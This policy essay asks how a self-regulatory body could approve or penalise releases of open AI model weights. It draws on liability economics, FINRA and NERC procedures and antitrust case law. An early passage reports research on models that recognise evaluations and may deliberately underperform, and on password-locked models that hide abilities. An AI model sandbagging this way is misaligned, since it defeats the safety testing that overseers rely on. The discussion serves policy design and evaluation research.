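Suppose the body's laboratory measures 24% on the hacking test and a second laboratory, using better tools, gets 35%. The higher score should normally count, unless there is a specific reason to distrust it, such as answers having leaked into the training data. Averaging the two would give 29.5% and clear the model, even though the second laboratory has shown that it can do tasks the first laboratory's staff could not get it to do. The developer could try to prove that the higher score is flawed, but it would have to keep the weights closed during the dispute.

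A model might also score low because it recognizes the test and behaves more cautiously than usual or deliberately does badly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Models have become much more capable since then. Keeping the questions secret, as Hassabis suggests, would not solve this, because a secret question can still look like a test.

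Further training also helps here. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. Training worked less well without good examples, which could easily be unavailable for the most dangerous tasks because few people can or should demonstrate them. Testers can also compare scores before and after training, since a sudden jump after a small amount of training suggests that the model already had the ability.

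### When equally capable weights are already public

The case for an exemption is that withholding weights achieves little once equally capable ones are public. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

The exemption could erode the threshold. Suppose the body allows any release that scores no more than two percentage points above the best public weights, because such a small increase seems harmless. After ten releases, the public could download a model that solves 50% of the tasks instead of 30%, even though no single release added more than two points. The exemption should therefore cover only models that are no better than what is already available. It should also ignore weights that a member published in breach of the rules, since counting them would allow further releases of equally capable models.

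To count as "no better", a model has to be no more capable on any listed hazard, even after further training, and no cheaper to use. A model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score but ran on a laptop would give many more people access to the same ability, so it should not qualify.

### Raising, lowering and emergencies

The threshold will need to move in both directions. Better defences might justify a higher threshold, for example if software companies could fix flaws within hours. New evidence that weaker models are already helping criminals would justify a lower one. Raising the threshold by mistake is harder to reverse, because the body cannot recall weights once they are released, whereas lowering it by mistake delays publication by some months.

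Raising the limit could require the full ballot and the agency's explicit approval. Under FINRA's arrangement, a rule passes if the SEC misses its deadline, which would be a bad default for a change that allows more weights to be released.

Tests will go out of date much faster than the limit itself. Hassabis would revise them about every quarter, so the body could go through a dozen versions in the three years that NERC spent on one reporting standard. Instead of voting on each version, members could vote on the hazard and the level of danger, and leave the questions to technical staff. To keep the limit equally strict, staff could run the old and new tests on the same set of models. If the old limit was 30% and models that solved 30% of the old tasks solve 42% of the new ones, the new limit would be 42%. The questions would also have to stay out of the public comment process, because developers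 could use them to train for the test and, in biology, they could help someone build a weapon. The body could start from NERC's separate procedure for standards on confidential subjects.

Some dangers need a response before a standard can be put to a vote. When data centres began disconnecting from the grid without warning, NERC opened a project in March 2026 to write standards for them and planned to file the first by the end of the year. In the meantime, its board approved an alert that urged grid companies to take seven steps and report back by 3 August. A similar alert might persuade a cautious AI developer to hold back a model, but it would not persuade a developer determined to publish.

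An AI body would need something closer to FINRA's rules that take effect on filing. The board could lower the limit immediately, and the agency would have 60 days to suspend the change. The emergency limit would lapse after, say, six months unless the members voted to keep it. Closed developers might call an emergency whenever a rival was about to publish, so only the independent governors should vote on whether to declare one.

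## Approval before release or punishment afterwards

A body with a release threshold could let developers test their own models and penalize any developer that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold. It could instead require pre-clearance, meaning developers need its approval before publishing any weights. FINRA and NERC rely mostly on penalties after a violation, but nobody can recall published weights, and the developer may be unable to pay for any resulting harm.

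### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the usual starting point for this choice, compares making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules in advance. Which works better depends on whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

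Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit into a formula. Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The company has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. It chooses *x* to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller, because the company cannot pay more than it owns. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on precautions.

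A safety rule avoids this problem, but in the model the regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. In Shavell's example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability works better than a rule if each company has $70,000 in assets and victims sue 65% of the time. The rule works better if each has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, even though more than half of the companies could still pay for their accidents in full.

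Of the four factors, knowledge most supports leaving the decision to developers. Shavell asks how much a public authority would know about the chance that a particular tree in his garden will fall on his neighbour's garage. Similarly, a developer knows its own training data and test results better than any outsider. But a government may know more about what a weapons programme lacks, and nobody knows in advance what strangers will do with a set of weights. The body can also require the developer to submit its test results with an application, which reduces the developer's advantage in knowledge.

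The ability to pay, however, favors approval before release. Shavell mentions nuclear accidents and collapsing dams as cases in which the losses could exceed the assets of whoever caused them, and a serious attack with a biological weapon is another.

Victims of a published model might also have trouble suing its developer. A criminal gang may never be caught, or may have used a copy that somebody else had renamed and retrained. Even if investigators identified the original weights, a court might decide that the gang, not the developer, caused the loss. Shavell describes a similar difficulty with cancer, which could come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes.

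Punishment afterwards is cheaper to administer, because nobody has to examine the conduct of people who cause no harm. Shavell (2012) argues that this gives the negligence rule a built-in advantage over regulation, since courts check a person's precautions only after an accident. Reviewing every trade in advance would be impractical for FINRA, but an AI body might have only a few dozen weight releases a year to review, and most would be nowhere near the threshold.

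### A release worth $1 billion

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets would gain $1 billion by publishing a model's weights, and there is a 2% chance that the model does $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $4 billion, four times the gain. But the developer can lose only the $20 billion it owns, so its expected liability is at most $0.4 billion, and publishing leaves it at least $0.6 billion better off on average. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, its expected liability would fall to $0.2 billion.

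Courts could not fix this by awarding higher damages, because the company could not pay them. It also has little reason to insure against the other $180 billion, since the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. Even if victims were certain to win, the threat of a lawsuit would outweigh the gain from publishing only if the company had more than $50 billion to lose. The largest technology companies have that much, but even one with $200 billion, which could pay in full, would still publish if it thought victims had less than a one-in-four chance of winning.

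The body could instead fine a developer for publishing a model above the threshold, without waiting for harm. If the fine were certain, just over $1 billion would be enough to deter this developer, which could afford to pay it. But the body would have to prove that the model was above the threshold, and the developer would dispute the tests. Pre-clearance also needs a penalty behind it, but the violation is much easier to prove because the body only has to show that the developer published without approval.

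### What a screen is worth

Now suppose that 2% of models like this one are dangerous, that each dangerous one does $200 billion of harm if published, and that the body tests them all before release. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones.

Dangerous models that pass the screen make up 0.4% of all models, so the expected harm falls from $4 billion to $0.8 billion per model. The screen also blocks some releases that would have earned $1 billion each. Averaged over all models, these lost gains are $0.098 billion from safe models and $0.016 billion from dangerous ones. Harm and lost gains together cost about $0.91 billion per model with the screen, compared with $4 billion without it. Publishing nothing would cost $1 billion per model in lost gains, so the screen is only slightly better than a complete ban.

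The table shows the average net benefit per model, in billions of dollars, when one assumption changes. Publishing nothing always gives zero. The figures leave out the cost of the review itself.

| Assumption changed | Publish everything | Use the screen | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.00 | +0.09 | Screen |
| Each release is worth $5 billion, including benefits to users | +1.00 | +3.63 | Screen |
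| Only 1 model in 10,000 is dangerous | +0.98 | +0.90 | Publish everything |
| A dangerous model adds only $5 billion of harm, because similar weights are public | +0.90 | +0.87 | Publish everything |
| 4% of models are dangerous | −7.00 | −0.73 | Publish nothing |
| The screen catches only 50% of dangerous models | −3.00 | −1.11 | Publish nothing |
| The screen wrongly stops 50% of safe models | −3.00 | −0.31 | Publish nothing |

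With the other numbers unchanged, the screen is the best policy if the share of models that are dangerous is between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 45. If dangerous models are rarer than that, the screen mostly stops safe ones. If they are more common, too many get through, and developers should withhold all weights of that kind.

Near the upper end of that range, where 2% of models are dangerous, the screen has to catch about 78% of the dangerous ones to be better than a ban. Nobody knows what share existing tests catch, because there have been too few known disasters to check them against. This is a reason to use pre-clearance for models near the threshold and a ban for those far above it.

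### The value of waiting

A model that has passed the screen still has about a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. After subtracting the expected harm of $0.9 billion, publishing it immediately is worth about $0.1 billion on average. A positive average isn't enough to justify publishing immediately, because publishing later may be worth more.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered this problem for natural land. The owner of a wilderness can preserve it now and develop it later, but cannot develop it and then restore it. Preserving it therefore has extra value if the owner expects to learn more about how valuable the wilderness is, even if the owner does not mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

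Suppose that waiting six months reduces the gain from publishing the model from $1 billion to $0.7 billion, but reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer then publishes only if it is safe, for an average benefit of about $0.7 billion, compared with $0.1 billion from publishing at once. If the six months revealed only half of the dangerous models, waiting would still be better, with an average benefit of about $0.25 billion.

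All of this advantage comes from the information. If the developer learned nothing during the six months, the expected harm would still be $0.9 billion and the gain would have shrunk to $0.7 billion. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of what one learns by waiting ($0.7 billion in this example) from the net value of waiting ($0.6 billion). A waiting period in which nobody runs new tests has no information value and only costs money.

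Waiting matters less for a model offered as a service, because its developer can earn money while learning and can switch the model off if something goes wrong.

### The case against making developers wait

A delay can cost an open developer more than it would a closed one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than a month before Amazon's Ergo, so even a short delay can lead businesses to build on a competing open model. If a model's $1 billion gain came evenly over six months, a 30-day delay would cost about a sixth of it. In the original example, that loss would make the screen slightly worse than publishing nothing.

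Some of the harm from waiting is irreversible too. A hospital that could have used an open model to find a flaw in its network may be attacked while the body is still deciding. Hugging Face needed a downloaded model to repel the attack on its systems. Defenders with access to a strong closed model lose less from a delay, but some cannot get access, and some cannot send confidential data to another company.

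Reviewers may also refuse too often. If somebody uses an approved model in a massacre, everyone will know who approved it, but the people whom a rejected safe model would have helped will probably never find out. Critics of drug regulation have long made the same complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration, since patients who die waiting for a medicine attract less attention than those an approved medicine kills.

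In the example, publishing a model is worthwhile if its chance of being dangerous is below 0.5%. A reviewer who weighs the harm ten times as heavily as the benefit would refuse anything above 0.05%. Reviewers who depend on developers for their budget or their next job might instead be too lenient. The two biases could partly cancel, but there is no guarantee that they would.

The body could reduce the bias by publishing its reasons and checking its past refusals. If a developer outside the agreement later published an equally capable model and no harm followed, that would be weak evidence that the refusal was mistaken, because a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none. The body could also measure its error rates directly by giving reviewers models whose dangerous abilities other staff had added or removed.

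### What FINRA already reviews in advance

As well as imposing penalties, FINRA reviews new firms, the terms on which brokers sell new shares, and some advertising before they reach the public.

| Act | What the firm files, and when | Without FINRA's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Joining as a new firm | An application, which FINRA has 180 days to decide | The firm cannot start business |
| Changing its business substantially | An application before the change | The firm has to wait |
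| Changing its owners | An application at least 30 days before the change | The change can go ahead, but FINRA may impose restrictions |
| Selling shares in a public offering | Offering documents and the brokers' pay, within three business days of filing with the SEC | No member may sell the shares, unless the offering is exempt |
| Advertising a fund using rankings devised for it | The advertisement and the data, at least 10 business days before use | The firm withholds it until it has made FINRA's changes |
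| Most other advertising for particular funds | The advertisement, within 10 business days after first use | The advertisement is already running |

The review of new firms is the most demanding. FINRA's *1014. Department Decision* lists fourteen standards, including adequate capital and a system for supervising staff. If the firm or its people have certain kinds of disciplinary record, FINRA presumes it should refuse the application unless the applicant shows otherwise. FINRA can also approve a firm with restrictions. FINRA's *How to Become a Member* gives applicants 60 days to answer the first request for information and 30 days to answer each later one.

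If FINRA takes longer than 180 days, the applicant can complain to its board. Within seven days, the board must order the staff to decide immediately or explain why they need more time, and it can give them at most another 90 days. An application is never approved just because FINRA is late. A rejected applicant has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, according to FINRA's *Membership Decision and Appeals*, and the rejection normally stands in the meantime.

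FINRA requires "advance notice—but not prior approval" for a change of owners, according to its *Changes of Ownership or Control*. It can do without prior approval because it can still restrict the firm afterwards. *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failing to Obtain Approvals* describes a broker that applied for approval five years after one ownership change and more than a year after another, and that accepted a censure and a fine. If an AI developer gave notice five years after publishing weights, a self-regulatory body would have nothing left to review.

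FINRA's *5110. Corporate Financing Rule* forbids brokers to sell shares in a public offering until FINRA has said that it does not object to the underwriting terms. FINRA checks whether the brokers' pay is fair, not whether the shares are a good investment. The company issuing the shares usually does not belong to FINRA, but it needs brokers who do. An AI body could similarly forbid model-hosting websites to carry unapproved weights. This would affect some developers that had refused to join, though they could still put the files on their own servers.

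The amount of advance review can depend on a firm's history, as it does for advertising under FINRA's rules. *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a new firm, during its first year, to file advertisements in public media 10 business days before using them. FINRA can impose the same wait on an established firm that has broken the standards. An AI body could reduce paperwork for a developer with a record of accurate filings, but it should still require testing because a mistaken release could not be undone.

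These rules show that an SRO can make members wait for approval and work to deadlines. They are weaker evidence that it could judge a dangerous technology. FINRA's staff compare documents with written standards, whereas an AI body would have to experiment on each model. FINRA can also later restrict or expel a firm that it should not have admitted.

### A procedure for weights

A developer would first notify the body and submit its own test results, a description of its training data and a hash of each file it wanted to publish. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code, so anyone could later check that the published weights were the ones the body had approved. Compressed versions have different hashes, so the developer would have to list those hashes too. The testers could work on the developer's computers to avoid creating another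 copy of the weights that spies could steal.

Once the developer had met any safeguards required for services, it could sell access to the model during the review. Sales would recover much of the cost of the delay, and thousands of users would find abilities and weaknesses that laboratory testers had missed. Selling access before releasing weights is not new to open developers, as Meta already had Muse Spark 1.2 on the market when it announced that it would release the weights. A small developer without its own service would need a cloud company to run the model for it.

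How people use a model through a service does not show what they could do after retraining it. Developers could learn some of this by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, where staff could see the results and stop dangerous attempts. The body's laboratory would still have to do its own retraining.

The laboratory could begin with a short round of tests to avoid holding up harmless models. In the earlier hacking example, where the limit was 30%, the laboratory could clear a model on that hazard within days if the model solved only 10% of the tasks even after some further training. Only models closer to the limit would go through the full review.

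The body would have to restrict resubmissions. If a screen catches 80% of dangerous models and its errors are independent across submissions, letting a developer submit the same dangerous model three times would lower the catch rate to 51%, making the screen worse than a ban in the earlier example. A developer should have to show what it has changed before it can try again, and the body should consider all the results together.

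Approval before release also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Silence should not count as approval, although it does when the SEC reviews FINRA's rules, but treating it as refusal would let the body block a release by doing nothing. FINRA's procedure for new firms is a better model. If the staff were late, the independent governors could give them one short extension, and would then have to decide on the evidence they had. The weights would stay closed throughout, and the developer could keep selling the service.

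A developer could appeal a refusal to a panel with no competitors on it, and then to the supervising agency. Short deadlines matter because an appeal that takes years amounts to a permanent refusal. They may also matter in court, where opponents could challenge prior approval as a restraint on speech.

Approvals need a safeguard that FINRA's procedure lacks. After approving a model, the body should make the developer wait about 10 more days before uploading it, so that the supervising agency, or a second laboratory that got a worse result, could object. An objection after the upload would achieve little. Hassabis proposes that developers work with the standards body on critical weaknesses found after release, but a developer cannot make people who have downloaded the weights install a repaired version.

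Approval should probably not fully protect a developer from lawsuits. Shavell finds that liability and regulation often work best together, and notes that following a safety rule generally does not protect a company from being sued. A developer that might still have to pay damages has a reason to report a danger it discovers after approval but before uploading the weights. However, the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than its creator, complying with standards set in advance should sometimes reduce or remove liability. Open weights fit that description because most of their users pay nothing. A reasonable compromise would limit liability for a developer that disclosed everything it knew, but not for one that concealed a bad result.

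### Is 30 days enough?

Both Hassabis's proposal and the June executive order would have developers share models "up to 30 days" before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under the order's explicit terms, its framework is not a preclearance requirement. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could share a model two days before release and stay within the window. For weight releases, the body would need to set a minimum period between sharing and release.

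The few known delays suggest that 30 days is short. OpenAI planned to publish gpt-oss in mid-July 2025 but postponed it to run more safety tests, and published it about three weeks later, on 5 August. OpenAI already knew the model and did not have to convince an outside reviewer. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks just to strengthen its safeguards.

A full review might follow this timetable, in which the durations are rough guesses:

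| Days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | The laboratory checks the files and runs the short tests. Models far below the limit leave the process here. |
| 11–50 | The laboratory removes the refusals, trains the model on hazardous subjects and tests it again. |
| 51–70 | Another laboratory repeats the tests with the closest results. |
| 71–80 | The body decides. |
| 81–90 | The supervising agency can object before the developer uploads the weights. |

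Thirty days would be enough for the short tests and perhaps for a first attempt at retraining, but not for a second laboratory to repeat the tests or for the body to resolve a disputed result. Tests of biological risk could take longer, because testing whether a model helps novices requires recruiting novices and watching them work. The body could run such trials occasionally, on a few models, to check whether faster tests predict their results.

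A full 90-day review could use up about half of closed models' lead over open ones on hacking, and a developer outside the agreement might publish an equally capable model before the review ended. But the lead also helps reviewers, because the body may have spent months testing closed models at a given level of ability by the time an open developer reaches it. Its staff would then know which tasks are the most revealing and how best to retrain a model for them. An open model that trails the frontier might therefore need much less than 90 days of review, while the first model to reach a new level of danger would need the full period.

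## What sanctions the body could impose

A developer could skip the review and upload its weights on the first day. Enforcement would have to deter this, but Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised AI body.

### How large a penalty has to be

The earlier condition for private bodies needs one change here, because a court may overturn the penalty. If *P* is the penalty and *u* is the chance that it survives appeals and lawsuits, with *d* and *g* still the chance of detection and the gain, the penalty deters the developer if

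*P* × *d* × *u* > *g*.

If the gain is $500 million, the chance of detection is 0.9, and courts uphold the penalty *P* half the time, *P* must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.45, or about $1.1 billion. That is about 15 times the total fines FINRA imposed in 2025 and 44 times the largest penalty in NERC's record.

The necessary penalty depends heavily on how the developer breaks the rule. The gain is $500 million in every row below, and the probabilities are invented.

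| Breach | *d* | *u* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication, with a dispute over the test score | 0.9 | 0.5 | $1.1 billion |
| The same, but the developer pays four years later and discounts the future by 10% a year | 0.9 | 0.5 | $1.6 billion |
| Open publication without the required approval | 0.9 | 0.9 | $620 million |
| A deliberate leak that looks like theft | 0.2 | 0.5 | $5 billion |

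Open publication is easy to detect, so a dispute over the model's score lowers *u* rather than *d*. The developer's lawyers can argue for years about whether the model solves 27% or 33% of the hacking tasks. Pre-clearance avoids most of that argument, so the penalty required in the third row is the smallest.

Leaks are harder to penalize. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Nobody showed that Meta intended this, but a developer that wanted its weights in circulation could share them just as loosely and claim they were stolen. The body could rarely prove intent. It could more easily prove poor security, so it should penalize a developer whose weights escape through negligence, whatever the developer intended. That would give the victim of a real theft a reason to hide it. A much smaller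 penalty for developers that report a theft within a day or so would make hiding it less attractive.

A company may have reasons besides profit to release weights. If its chief executive thinks open weights are good for the world, a penalty based on profit will be too small to deter the release.

### What the body could take away

The body could impose sanctions other than fines, but most of them depend on someone outside it. The speeds and costs given here are rough judgements.

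| Sanction | Who has to cooperate | Speed | Cost to a large developer | Works without a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or agreed damages | The developer, or a court | Months to years | Whatever the contract or law allows | Yes, against members |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money | Days | The size of the deposit | Yes, against members |
| Suspension or expulsion | The other members | Days to weeks | Low, unless membership brings a lot | Yes, with some antitrust risk |
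| Bar on named officers | Other employers | Weeks to months | Low for the company, high for the person | Barely |
| Publicity | Journalists and customers | Hours | Usually low | Yes |
| Loss of threat information | The other members | Hours | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Dearer insurance | Insurers | Next renewal | Low if the developer can bear its own losses | Yes, but weakly |
| Refusal by hosts and cloud companies | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Hours to weeks | Anything from almost nothing to the whole business | Yes, if each decides alone |
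| Loss of government contracts | Federal agencies | Months | Depends on its federal sales | Yes, if the administration agrees |
| Loss of legal protection | Courts | Years | Possibly very high | Mostly not |

### Fines and deposits

A member could agree in its contract to pay a set sum for a breach. If it refused to pay, the body would have to sue. US courts generally enforce damages agreed in advance only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they reject a sum that serves purely as punishment. Most of the harm from dangerous weights would fall on people outside the agreement, and the other members might struggle to prove losses close to $1.1 billion. A statute could authorize the fines directly, as federal law does for the power grid.

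The body could require each member to deposit money with a bank or trustee, which would release it to the body after a finding of breach. A developer that objected would have to sue to get its money back. It could still argue that the forfeiture was a disguised punishment, but the body would not have to sue a company that had already left to collect the money.

The deposit is expensive, but its yearly cost is only the extra return the member could have earned elsewhere. If a developer could earn 8% a year by investing the money in its own business and the account pays 4%, a $1.1 billion deposit costs it $44 million a year. Google could afford that, but a small open-weight developer probably could not, so the body might accept a bank's guarantee or set deposits according to what each member could gain from a breach.

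The contract also has to prevent a member from resigning, collecting its deposit and then releasing a model's weights. The body could hold deposits for a year after a member leaves and keep applying the release threshold to any model the member trained before leaving. Forfeited money should go to potential victims or to the people who defend them, for example by paying for repairs to vulnerable software. If it went to the other members, they would profit from finding a rival guilty.

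### Officers and reputation

Thomas suggests that each developer designate safety officers, and that the body could require anyone who signs off on an evaluation to hold a licence it issues. An officer who could lose that licence, and with it a career at any member company, has a good reason not to sign a misleading report. The licence would also give safety staff a professional standing independent of their employer, like that of actuaries and lawyers.

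But the person who decides to publish the weights is more likely to be the chief executive, who would not need a licence. If a statute gave it the power, the body could bar that person from the industry, as FINRA bars brokers. Without a statute, a bar would be an agreement among competitors not to hire someone, which would create its own antitrust problem. It would also have no effect on a chief executive whose company had left the body.

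Publicity is the main sanction behind the September accord at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg called it a start. Bad publicity might work against a hidden breach, such as lax security or a model trained to do badly on tests, because customers and investors would learn something new. It would have very little effect on an open weight release, because the developer has already announced the release and may well be proud of it.

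### Insurers, hosts and government buyers

Insurers would have less influence over AI developers than over nuclear operators, because no federal rule requires AI developers to buy insurance. Some may want it for ordinary lawsuits. Duball notes that Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots in the prospectus for its share offering. An insurer could charge less to a developer that followed the body's rules, but if the developer broke them by releasing weights, the insurer would normally raise the price only at the next renewal, perhaps ten months after the release.

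Hosting sites can act within hours. If a site such as Hugging Face removed a model's weights, casual users would have more trouble finding them, although the developer could post them on its own server. A cloud company could go further and stop renting computers to the developer. That could ruin a start-up that trains on rented machines, but it would hardly affect Google or Meta, which have their own data centres.

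Thomas proposes duties for hosts of foreign models, and Congress could extend them to companies that serve a developer in breach. Until then, each host would have to decide for itself whether to serve such a developer, as each browser maker decides which certificate authorities to trust.

Government purchasing could be used as a sanction sooner, because Thomas's interim purchasing rule needs only CAISI-approved testing guidelines, not a new statute. But a president could drop the rule as easily as a predecessor imposed it. The rule would also matter much less to a company that earns most of its money from advertising than to one that sells models to federal agencies.

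The value of a legal protection depends on what it covers. In the earlier example of a release worth $1 billion, the developer's expected liability was at most $0.4 billion, so losing complete protection for that one model would not outweigh the gain. Losing protection for everything the company sells might outweigh it, especially now that developers face more lawsuits, such as the class action OpenAI is defending over the break-in at Hugging Face. Only a legislature could grant such protection in full. Even without that protection, a victim's lawyer could cite a breach of the industry's own rules as evidence of negligence.

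None of these sanctions has to reach $1.1 billion alone. Suppose the developer with $500 million to gain faces a $400 million fine and would lose federal business worth $200 million in profit, each with an even chance of standing up in court. It has also deposited $300 million, which it forfeits if it publishes without approval, and courts would uphold that 90% of the time. With a 0.9 chance of detection, the expected losses are:

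- $180 million from the fine
- $90 million from the federal business
- $243 million from the deposit

The total is $513 million, which is barely enough to make publishing unprofitable. If the administration keeps buying from the developer, the total falls to $423 million and publishing becomes profitable again.

### Why expulsion is weak

An expelled developer loses only the benefits of membership. The Frontier Model Forum is the best existing example of a body that gives its members something outsiders lack. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

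In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or tamper with models; and findings about dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the arrangement to develop test datasets.

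OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that extract large numbers of answers from their models to copy them, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This detection work probably has more commercial value than the safety information, since it protects the product they sell.

Very little of this would matter to a developer about to publish its weights. A list of jailbreaks helps a company that can block them on its own service, but it is much less useful for a model whose safeguards any user can remove. Warnings about copying are even less useful to a company that is giving the model away. The Forum's main benefit therefore matters most to closed developers, which are the least likely to break a release agreement.

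The threat of expulsion is also getting weaker. In its February update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. This is sensible for safety, since an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's. But an expelled developer might then keep much of what it was supposed to lose. Cutting the developer off completely would be worse for its users, who would be more exposed to attacks that every other developer knew about.

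Suppose membership saves a developer $20 million a year in security work, and the developer expects to stay for ten years. Ignoring interest, expulsion would cost it $200 million. With the probabilities from the first example, the expected loss is $90 million, against a gain of $500 million.

For expulsion to be an effective penalty, the body would need to offer benefits that open developers want and that it can withdraw without making anyone less safe. Faster reviews would qualify, since a few weeks matter to a developer competing with a rival's open model. So would approvals that foreign governments accept, because developers would not have to repeat the tests in each country. Members could also receive a certificate of compliance, which corporate customers might come to require, as many already do for data security. A vote on the rules would be another benefit, particularly for a developer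 that expects the others to write rules that disadvantage it.

The body could also lend members its testing laboratory and specialist staff. This could be the most valuable benefit for a small developer, but a company such as Meta can build its own laboratory and hire its own specialists.

### When a refusal to deal is illegal

The more expulsion harms a member, the more likely a court is to object to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by their effects on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Some are so likely to be harmful that courts condemn them per se, without hearing evidence of their benefits. A group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, can be judged either way.

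The closest precedent for a private enforcement body is the Fashion Originators' Guild of America. Clothing makers formed it in the 1930s because their original dress designs had no patent or copyright protection and other manufacturers were selling cheaper copies. Guild members refused to supply any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off. The Guild put the names of retailers that refused to cooperate on red cards so that manufacturers would know not to sell to them.

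The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, and it ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a shop on the red list. One member paid $1,500, and the Guild warned that the next offender would pay $5,000. At its height the scheme protected 4,000 new designs a month, according to *The Fashion Originators’ Guild of America*, a chapter on the Guild's history. Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week* credits the scheme with reducing copies of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75%.

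The Fashion Originators' Guild of America was an unusually effective self-regulatory body until the U.S. Supreme Court ended it in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Its 176 dress manufacturers made more than 60% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, so few shops could manage without them. The Court described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. It held that the Commission had been right to exclude evidence that the Guild's boycott was reasonable and protected workers and consumers. Manufacturers could not combine to suppress copying themselves, even if copying was unlawful.

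An AI body that tested models, heard appeals, fined members and told hosts to boycott a developer would closely resemble the Guild. The AI body's purpose would be better, but the Guild's lawyers also argued that the Guild had a good purpose.

A statute can help. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, depended on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. Neither of his two firms was a member. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines without warning Silver, and it refused to explain when he telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask. One of his firms soon stopped operating.

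In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court majority found that cutting a nonmember dealer's direct phone lines to Exchange members would have been illegal per se under antitrust law if no other law had applied. But the Securities Exchange Act required the Exchange to regulate its members, including some of their dealings with outsiders. The Court therefore allowed self-regulation that restrained trade, but only as far as the Act's aims made it necessary. The Exchange lost because none of those aims required it to cut off the dealer without telling him why or letting him reply.

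In Silver's case, the Court also held that the Exchange's members had acted collectively, even though each had only promised on joining to follow the Exchange's orders. Members of an AI body who had made the same kind of promise therefore could not rely on it to argue that they never jointly decided to boycott anyone.

The third case is more favorable to private bodies. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative for about 100 office-supply retailers. It sold to members and non-members at the same price but paid members a yearly rebate. In 1978 it expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific said it was expelled because it also ran a wholesale business that competed with the cooperative. Northwest said it was because Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

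In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a ruling that Northwest, a cooperative, had acted illegally per se by expelling Pacific without a fair procedure. The Court held that the legality of an expulsion under antitrust law does not depend on the procedure used. For the expulsion to be illegal per se, Pacific had to show that Northwest had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Pacific had shown neither, so the Court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason.

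Pacific's rebates in its last year came to about $10,000, or 0.13% of its $7.6 million in sales. Under this ruling, a body can fairly safely expel a member that loses so little. If an AI body controlled access to cloud computing, or to a certificate that every large customer required, expulsion would be a real threat, but also much harder to defend in court. Fair hearings would still be wise, because they would give a statutory body some of the protection that the Exchange lacked and help any organization show that it had a reason other than hurting a rival.

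Cloud companies make the antitrust problem worse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest American clouds, develop AI models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If they agreed to cut off a developer that published weights, they would be competitors jointly denying it an essential service. It would be safer for the body to publish its findings and let each host apply its own terms of service. Even then, the three companies would risk a lawsuit if they all made the same decision in the same week.

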